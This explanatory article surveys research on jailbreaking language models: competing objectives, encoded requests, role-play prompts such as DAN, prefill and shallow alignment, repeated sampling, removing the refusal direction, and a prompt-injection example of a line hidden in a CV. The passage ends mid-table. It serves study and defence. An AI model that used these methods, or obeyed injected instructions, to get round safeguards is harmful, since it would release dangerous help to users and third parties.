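# Why language models can be jailbroken, and why lightly aligned open models are more exposed

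## What is a jailbreak, and what makes a model open or lightly aligned?

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Users found the first ones for ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it in late 2022. Researchers still find new ones, although some models are far easier to jailbreak than others. A model's vulnerability depends partly on how thoroughly its developer trained it to refuse, and partly on whether users can download its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and run it on their own machines. Some well-known downloadable models also appear to have had little safety training, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one property for those of the other.

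### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large amount of internet text, much of it poor. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since its training text contains both patterns. It has not been trained to recognize which questions to refuse.

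Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer assembles a much smaller set of conversations with ideal assistant replies and trains the model on them, still by next-token prediction. If some of those conversations pair a harmful request with a refusal, the model learns to refuse similar requests. Then people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Alignment training is the general name for any training, after the base stage, that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

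NIST adds that attackers can later target this training to recover the capabilities it was supposed to curb. Dangerous knowledge can thus survive alignment training, and the attacker then has to get past the refusal. A pure base model has no trained refusal to get past, so the word "jailbreak" hardly applies.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The term "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. Unix administrators could confine a program to one part of a file system, called a "jail", and the term may come from tools for escaping it. Owners of iPhones and PlayStation consoles later used it for removing the manufacturer's limits on what their devices would run. ChatGPT's limits lay largely in its trained behaviour, so users could get around them by typing prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected examples and reported that users had several working methods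 by that evening. The best-known early prompt, DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), had the chatbot play an alter ego without its rules. A CNBC story carried by Newsio (2023) dates the first version to December 2022.

Some definitions of a jailbreak are broader than others. NIST defines it as an attack in which the system's own user writes prompts to get around restrictions on a model's output. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also includes changes to the model's weights. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing open and closed models, because anyone can prompt either kind, but changing a model's weights mostly requires access to them.

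Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the attacker is normally the user and wants something the model refuses to give. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model acts on the line as if the recruiter had written it. Here the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attack also doesn't need forbidden content, since approving a CV is an ordinary task for the model.

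Jailbreaking and prompt injection can combine, as when hidden text carries a jailbreak, and writers often confuse them. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained about this confusion. Two months earlier, he had objected that NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition partly addresses his objection by putting jailbreaks under the broader heading of "direct prompting attacks", but another passage still describes an attacker using a prompt to "inject" a jailbreak.

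### What stands between a request and a harmful answer

Suppose someone types a harmful request into a commercial chatbot. An input filter, a separate classifier, may check the request first and block it. If the request passes, the host's software places it after a system prompt, standing instructions that describe the assistant's job and may rule out certain topics. The model then answers or, if its refusal training takes effect, refuses. An output filter can check the answer before the user sees it. Some developers also monitor the model's intermediate reasoning, a safeguard that the research nonprofit FAR.AI lists as standard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The host can also watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts.

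A closed model is available only through a service its developer controls, so the developer can keep all of these layers in place. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone with the hardware can download, run and change. Refusal training is included in the download because it is stored in the weights, but the new owner writes the system prompt. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off, and that nobody can monitor all the copies from one place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes another safeguard that remains after download, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

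Developers also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

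A company that serves an open model from its own website can still put the outer layers back. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests a defence of this kind around two small open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems. The same weights may therefore be protected by five layers on one site and by refusal training alone on a laptop.

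### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets a compliant answer. A judge scores the answers, and may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

If an attack gets one try at each of 50 harmful requests and the judge accepts 5 of the answers, its success rate is 10%. The rate rises if the attack gets more tries and a request counts as a success when any of them works. If every try has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 10%, ten tries raise the rate to about 65%, though neither the model nor the attack has changed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. The formula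 is only a guide, because real requests differ in difficulty and real attackers learn from failures.

Their experiment with Meta's Llama 2 suggests that the effect is real all the same. Asked 50 harmful questions plainly, with no attack, the model complied with none. The researchers then put each question to it 100 times in unchanged wording, and on half of them the stricter of two judges found at least one harmful answer. (The looser judge found one on all 50, but some of the output was incoherent or off the subject.)

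The judge can matter even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tried one attack that relies on less common languages, in which models have had little safety training, on 50 requests and three models, 150 cases in all. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes, or 96.0%. A trained classifier counted 94. A language model that also asked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers read a set of 50 responses from one model, they found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. That contains no refusal, and no help either. (Scores that grade how much harm an answer could do, instead of passing or failing it, are a refinement of the same idea.)

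Changing the judge can also change how models rank. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven small open models. Llama-3.1-8B was the second most resistant under the main judge, with an attack success rate of 18.4%, but the least resistant under a rule-based judge, at 40.8%. Mistral-7B's rate was 62.0% under the main judge, 39.6% under the rule-based judge, and 8.8% when only fully harmful answers counted.

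An attack's success rate also needs to be compared with how often the model answers harmful requests without an attack. In that study, Mistral-7B answered 46% of the harmful requests when testers simply asked, but only 36% under one family of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore reports the difference between the two conditions. Across the systems it covers, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one.

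### Light alignment, and four kinds of model

Light alignment means alignment training with little refusal data and little training against hostile inputs. Developers may stop early for reasons that include cost and a dislike of models that refuse harmless requests. No standard unit exists for how much alignment training a model has had, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence.

One sign is how a model treats a harmful request that comes with no disguise. Six of the seven models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* complied with 4% or fewer, which makes Mistral-7B's 46% look like a shortage of refusal training more than a weakness to clever prompts. (The rule-based judge put it at 16%, still a good deal.)

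Another is how much hostile testing the developer reports. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public record in mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 report included a brief safety evaluation, but they could find no adversarial testing in it. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations at all. Missing reports are only weak evidence of missing tests, since a company may test and not publish. But open developers do differ in how much they report. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of open models, covers 88 safety tasks in chat, with 16,458 scored answers per model, and another 311 tasks in which the model acts as an agent, some with hostile instructions planted in what it reads.

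Leaving safety to whoever deploys the model can also be a sign of light alignment, but it is misleading on its own. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI tells some deployers to add safeguards, yet gpt-oss-120b is among the more resistant open models.

The table sorts models that researchers tested in 2026 by these two properties. The columns are based mostly on how the models behaved under attack, because nobody outside the companies can see how much alignment training the models had. Inferring this from behavior is even less certain for closed models, because testers attack the whole service, including its filters.

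| | Heavily aligned, judging by tests | Lightly aligned, judging by tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 |
| **Closed** | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |

A model can be both open and heavily aligned, though people tend to forget this. *aiXamine* (2026) ran the same jailbreak tests on open and closed models and scored their resistance out of 100. Two open Qwen3.5 models got 99, slightly above Claude-4.5, and the open gpt-oss-120b got 92. The closed Grok 3 got 47, below even the open DeepSeek-R1 at 52. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tried 30 attacks on gpt-oss-120b and found an average success rate of 9.13%, though one of the attacks worked 82% of the time. The average for the closed GPT-5.1 was 29.5%.

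The evidence for the lightly aligned open models is narrower. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak already public for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on cyberattack tasks, and according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped without pushback. TechInformed notes that its developer, Moonshot, has since released the weights. One MLCommons benchmark result seems to conflict with this evidence, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. But that result measures only the change, and a model can show no increase while giving many unsafe answers in both conditions.

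Closed models vary just as widely. Cisco tested 15 of them with single prompts and recorded attack success rates from 2.19% to 64.91%. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable inputs that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026, their random search found 63 against Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its own index.

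Some models don't fit well in any cell. One is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". F5 ranked it 24th of 31 on security. In its summary of the assessment, NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. NIST added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists prompts.

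## Why can a prompt undo what training put in?

Dangerous knowledge can survive alignment training, so a jailbreak prompt only has to make refusal no longer the most likely reply. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why prompts can do this: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Researchers still use these two categories to classify jailbreaks.

### Competing objectives

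Developers train a chatbot to predict text well, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals conflict when a prompt makes refusal look like poor text prediction or disobedience to a harmless instruction. The model may then comply with a harmful request because the first two goals outweigh the third.

In one example from Wei and colleagues, the prompt includes a harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply as if agreeing to help. The model follows it because developers penalize needless refusals. In the text the model learned from, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model continues with an answer by predicting text as usual. Another example exploits instruction-following more directly by forbidding the wording that refusals normally use.

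They tested both explanations on GPT-4 by changing the part of the prompt that was supposed to matter. Replacing the willing opening with a neutral one reduced the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 22% to 6%. Reversing the wording rules reduced it from 25% to zero. The test had only 32 requests, so the first difference amounts to five answers, but both changes had effects in the predicted direction.

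*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) assigns harmful requests that pose as educational questions to the same group. Such a request may state its subject openly and rely on the claimed purpose to make helping look more appropriate.

### Mismatched generalization

Pre-training covers a wide range of text, including minor languages, file formats and ciphers. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly of ordinary conversation. As a result, the model can understand some harmful requests in forms it never learned to refuse, and it answers them as it would any other request.

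Wei and colleagues showed this with Base64, a standard encoding that computers use to send data as text. GPT-4 had learned from web text to read Base64, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of requests in Base64, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. Developers had probably never thought to include encoded requests in the refusal data.

This helps an attacker only if the model is competent in the unfamiliar form. Nguyen and colleagues examined an attack through less common languages, which relies on the same gap but obtained very little real help.

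Peláez-González and colleagues add a further weakness, lack of robustness. In this case, safety training covered the kind of request but with too few examples, so a small change to the input can make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. This differs in degree from mismatched generalization, where training included no refusal examples for that kind of input. Light alignment should leave more kinds of input with few or no refusal examples.

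Combinations of jailbreak techniques may be especially hard to cover in safety training, because their number grows much faster than any training set. In a small test on the open model gpt-oss-20b, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that techniques that mostly failed alone often succeeded together.

### What the 2023 test found, and the argument about scale

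Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a plain request as a control, on some of the most capable and most heavily safety-trained models then available. The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers had already worked on them. The researchers read every answer themselves and counted it as harmful if it addressed the forbidden request, even if the answer was poor.

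| Share of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| The role-play prompt that worked best on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

They then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests that GPT-4 and Claude had both refused when asked plainly. At least one of the attacks worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

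Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and the training worked so well that the model refused even a harmless question inside a role-play prompt. Claude was still vulnerable to other kinds of attack, so the training had blocked one technique without fixing the general weakness.

These models are long obsolete, but the paper also argues that larger models trained in the same way would still have both failures. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards. The method behind InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, penalizes the model for moving too far from its base version, which creates a tension between safety and text prediction at any model size. Mismatched generalization could get worse with scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests because it mostly couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them, which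 gave it a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The claim is only about scale, and it has held up reasonably well. Timm and colleagues got very different results when they searched for universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, although both are large recent models, so something other than size must account for most of the difference. The explanation behind the claim is less certain. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of the models they tested and had to infer what it left out, and two years later Peláez-González and colleagues still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

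### Which character is answering?

Another explanation is that a prompt can change which character the model plays. To predict text by all sorts of writers, a base model has to learn to imitate them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that later training refines one of the characters the model has learned, the helpful Assistant, and makes it the default. The paper acknowledges that Jacob Andreas, Murray Shanahan and others had discussed the idea before. On this view, a prompt is evidence about who is speaking. The DAN prompt of 2022 supplied evidence for a character without rules, and the model continued the text as that character would.

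Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters and recorded its internal activity. The activity varied mainly along one axis, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the reviewers and consultants. The base models they examined already had a similar axis, and pushing activity towards its Assistant end produced more text by therapists and consultants. This suggests that the Assistant is partly built from helpful people in the training text.

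They then paired harmful questions with prompts that assigned the model a character likely to answer them, making 1,100 pairs. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions were asked alone. To test whether the change of character was a cause, they kept the internal activity in Qwen and Llama from falling below a level typical of the Assistant. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This strongly supports the persona account, though about two-fifths of the harmful replies remained.

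Distance from the Assistant only partly explains harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" personas lie about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature also caused drift, even without an attack. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

The account fits other jailbreaks less well. An encoded request doesn't suggest a new character, yet such requests worked on Claude v1.3, which resisted nearly all role-play. Strings of apparent nonsense, which researchers find by automated search, are even harder to explain, because it is unclear why they would be evidence of a more compliant speaker. Marks and colleagues concede this, and suggest that the strings exploit something like a software bug to make the model begin its reply as if complying. The opening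 then serves as evidence that the Assistant has agreed. This is plausible, but it again relies on the tendency to continue text that Wei and colleagues had described, and it doesn't explain how the strings force that opening.

### Misaligned, or only gullible?

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that the Assistant gives harmful answers because training failed to give it the right aims, rather than because someone tricked it. Inner misalignment means that a model behaved as intended in training but learned some other rule, which shows when conditions change. "Don't help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule, common in the training text and heavily reinforced, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow it. Models can evidently recognize that a nerve agent recipe is harmful, yet changing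 the language or format of the request can be enough to get one. The post therefore concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule.

One commenter replied that only a character can have aims, and that a model contains many characters. On this view, when a prompt brings up a different character, the Assistant is as well aligned as before but is no longer the one answering. The post's author accepted much of this but replied that users deal with the whole model. For alignment to be easy in practice, developers would have to make the Assistant both good and hard to displace, and jailbreaks show that they have not managed the second.

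The same commenter also pointed to jailbreaks that leave the Assistant in place and tell it a false story in which helping would be right. Believing the story shows poor judgement of evidence, but it also suggests that the model has absorbed some moral reasoning, because otherwise the appeal would have no effect. Another participant objected that nonsense strings don't make a model believe anything false, and that a person who could be talked into murder while knowing it was wrong would count as unethical.

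Both explanations fit real cases. Jailbreaks that use false stories look like gullibility, while failures on encoded or translated requests look like a rule learned too narrowly. Gullibility should shrink as models get better at spotting implausible claims, whereas a narrow rule can fail in more places as models gain abilities. Which explanation fits a given case depends largely on whether the model still recognizes the request as harmful while it answers. Researchers can partly test this by measuring internal refusal signals.

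### How much text does it take?

If a prompt is evidence about which character is speaking, enough evidence for another character should outweigh any initial preference for the Assistant. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a formal version of this claim.

They treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well behaved part:

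P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the share of the bad part before any prompt, and it must be above zero. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the bad part's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. The two parts must also be distinguishable. In text that the bad part generates, each new sentence must favour the bad part over the good one by more than β nats on average, however much text came before. (A nat is a unit of evidence. One nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.)

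Under these assumptions, for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad part after a prompt are its initial odds multiplied by how much likelier the prompt is under P₋ than under P₊. Each sentence multiplies that ratio by about e^β or more, so a long enough prompt makes the bad part dominate for any α above zero.

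The theorem guarantees only that a prompt can bring the average behaviour of the next sentence close to that of the bad part. People sometimes take it to prove that a prompt can make any possible output almost certain. A commenter on the forum post made that claim, then withdrew it after rereading the paper.

A simplified version that counts tokens shows how the cost grows. Suppose the compliant mode starts with share a and every prompt token adds b nats of evidence for it. After n tokens its odds are (a/(1 − a)) × e^(bn), which reach even when

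n = ln((1 − a)/a) / b

When b is 0.1, each token raises the odds by about 10%. The attacker needs about 46 tokens if a is 0.01, and about 138 if training has pushed a down to one in a million. Cutting the starting share by a factor of ten thousand only triples the prompt length, because each tenfold cut in a adds about 23 tokens. Light alignment can therefore be overcome with a shorter prompt, but heavier alignment increases the required length slowly.

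Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 for Llama 2 models, which means a starting share between roughly one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. But they estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence, and in their main experiment about three sentences were enough to make the 13-billion-parameter chat model show the unwanted behaviour. The behaviours tested were mild (disagreeableness and hostility to immigration), so the figures may not apply to dangerous requests.

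They also found that β was about one-fifth as large in the base model as in the aligned one. They conjecture that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so each sentence of a hostile prompt has more effect. In the simplified version, raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the 138 tokens to 28, fewer than the lightly aligned model needed.

The same framework covers some common defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps, but the attacker can offset it by adding text in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more overall. Drawing n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (ln n)/β sentences to the bound.

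Real models depart from these assumptions. Nobody can extract the bad part from a model, or confirm that it would stay bad after every prompt, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Further text may also stop adding evidence as a prompt gets longer, in which case the logarithmic formula fails. The evidence may even reverse once a developer has trained a model to refuse a familiar kind of jailbreak. Text that used to favour compliance then favours refusal, b turns negative, and adding more of the same text makes refusal more likely. Claude v1.3's score of zero on the role-play prompt that worked best on GPT-4 looks like an example of this reversal.

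Another objection, from the forum discussion, is that a working prompt can exist but take too long to find, just as a password can take too long to guess. The stand-in experiment is a partial answer, since it produced working prompts for a real model. But the theorem covers only a model with fixed weights and no filters. It also covers only the next sentence, while a useful harmful answer may run to several pages.

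### What repeated tries add

An attacker can also ask many times, even if the model is unlikely to comply on any one try. If the tries are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per try, that comes to about 95% over 300 tries.

Heavier alignment protects better against blind repetition than against long prompts. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes roughly 3/*p* tries, so a tenfold cut in *p* means the attacker needs ten times as many, whereas a tenfold cut in *a* required only 23 more tokens. If the formula holds, refusal training should resist blind repetition better than any other attack.

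Using the average success rate to predict the result of many tries often fails for a set of requests, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose half of them succeed 2% of the time and half never do. The average is 1%, but 300 tries will succeed on about half of the requests, not the 95% expected if each had a 1% chance per try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that tries at a single request are independent, but lets the chance of success vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unanswered then falls roughly as a power of the number of tries. With an exponent of 0.4, the value used in a simulation in the paper, doubling the tries removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures.

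From 100 tries per request, their method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tests independence more closely, with a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps and escape by chance over a barrier. Each request has a barrier of its own, and each random variation of the prompt adds another. The chance of a harmful completion is

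p = e^(−A − H/T)

where A belongs to the request, H to the variation, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Completions of the same variation share the same H. If H is high, they will probably all fail together, so ten completions of one variation are worth less than one completion of each of ten variations. Tries are independent only once the request and the variation are fixed, or when every try uses a fresh variation of the same request.

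To check this, Biroli fitted the model to two small Qwen chat models on 400 harmful requests, with up to 100 variations of each, and predicted the results of a separate run with 10,000 variations. The predicted share of unanswered requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2, because failures did not follow a fixed power law but fell faster and faster as the number of tries increased. The simple formula applied again at the very end, when only the hardest request still mattered, but a longer list of requests would have delayed that point.

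The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and from random variations, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from each failure. The judges are a bigger problem, because people who checked a sample of answers from the smaller Qwen model agreed with only 14% of the main judge's verdicts that an answer was harmful. The predictive model still predicted well under a stricter judge, but its success rates don't measure real harm.

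With that caution, Biroli's comparison of a base model with its aligned version gives some idea of how much protection alignment adds. Under the same disturbance, a typical request to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had a barrier of 0.72, or about a 49% chance of success per try. In the chat version the barrier was 4.40, or about 1.2%, so an attacker would need about 56 tries for an even chance. The chat version's barriers also varied far more between requests. An even chance would take about 10 tries for a request whose barrier was one standard deviation below the average, and about 330 for a request one standard deviation above it.

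## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds?

Biroli compared a base model with its chat version request by request. Comparing them token by token shows where alignment training changes a reply. In the models researchers have examined, most of the change is in the first few words, so an attack that alters those words avoids most of the training's effect. Other studies look at the model's internal activity to find what starts a refusal and how attacks prevent it.

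### Alignment a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

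The researchers tested the effect of such openings by starting the base models' replies with them. Without an added opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 16.4% when its reply began with "I cannot", and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the same two openings, the rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%. Neither base model had any refusal training, but in ordinary text people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. Alignment training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its replies.

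To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave both versions of a model the instruction and the answer up to some point, and compared their predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln(P_aligned(v) / P_base(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero if the two versions make identical predictions, and it grows as they diverge. It was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Deep inside a harmful answer, the chat model predicted much the same words as the model without safety training.

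D shows that predictions differ but not whether they are safer, so the researchers also tested behaviour. They used a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's own reply (who can write one depends partly on who runs the model). The Llama chat model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the prefill was the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it was the first 40. The researchers then trained the model further on replies that turn back to refusal partway through a harmful answer, and the 40-token rate fell to 4.5%. This suggests that shallowness was a cause of the failure.

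Qi and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of alignment training. People writing example replies for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has almost no harmful continuations to penalize. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also found, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, that safety training had changed the model most at early positions in a reply and left it close to the base model at later ones.

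An invented example shows how much depth matters. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of turning to refusal at the first token of its reply, and a 0.1% chance at each of the next 200. It complies only if it never turns, and the chance of that is

0.01 × 0.999^200 ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8%. If an attack makes the first token go the other way, only the later chances remain, and compliance rises to 0.999^200, or about 82%. Now suppose the later chances are 2% each. Even after the first token has gone wrong, the model complies only about 2% of the time (0.98^200 ≈ 0.018).

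The first model complies with about 0.8% of plain requests and the second with about 0.02%, so both would look safe in an ordinary test. The example assumes that the chance of refusing later in the response stays fixed. In real models it probably falls as harmful text builds up, since longer prefills made Llama comply more often.

Several attacks that look unrelated also take advantage of shallow alignment. Wei and colleagues had already shown the effect of asking the model to begin its reply willingly. The automated searches that produce nonsense strings usually look for text that makes such an opening likely. Sampling many replies with more randomness will sometimes produce an unusual first word, and the rest of the reply may follow from it. Qi and colleagues don't claim that shallowness explains every jailbreak. Training can also make alignment deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*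 (2026) reports that training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100, compared with a standard method.

### The refusal direction

Researchers look at a model's activations to learn what makes it refuse, which token predictions don't show. Activations are lists of numbers, one list for each token, that every layer updates as the model processes text. In Gemma-7B each list has 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in that space.

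Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal by subtraction. They gave each model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and took the difference:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

Averaging cancels much of what varies from one instruction to the next, such as topic and length, and leaves what consistently separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction lies entirely along the first number. Removing the direction from an activation means setting the first number to zero and leaving the second unchanged.

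The researchers tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was removed, which shows that refusal depended on it. Adding the direction was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests.

One direction among thousands has a surprisingly large effect on whether the model refuses, which suggests that alignment training left most of the model's knowledge and skill unchanged and added something like a switch. An attack can then release answers on all dangerous subjects by weakening one signal, rather than defeating a separate safeguard for each. Arditi and colleagues found that a nonsense string weakened this signal in one of the smallest models they tested. That would help explain the strings that the persona account doesn't explain well, since a string can suppress a signal without meaning anything.

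The direction's meaning is less clear than its effect. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them, so the subtraction may capture more than refusal.

A single direction is useful for controlling refusal but doesn't fully describe it, since other directions are also involved. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals for lack of ability and responses to requests that were too vague. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing (turning down harmless requests). The paper's explanation is that all these kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features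 shape the style of each kind. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can each control refusal.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Another correction is that recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are separate. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model carries a harm signal at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal signal at the formatting tokens just after it. Because one signal can be present without the other, measuring both offers a way to test whether a jailbroken model is misaligned or has merely been fooled.

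In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals under three families of attack, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They found each signal's direction by comparing 300 harmful prompts with 300 harmless ones. In Llama, the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers but separate in the late ones, where an input can raise one signal without the other. Plain harmful requests raised both signals, and harmless requests raised neither. The successful jailbreaks produced three different patterns.

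| Attack family | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
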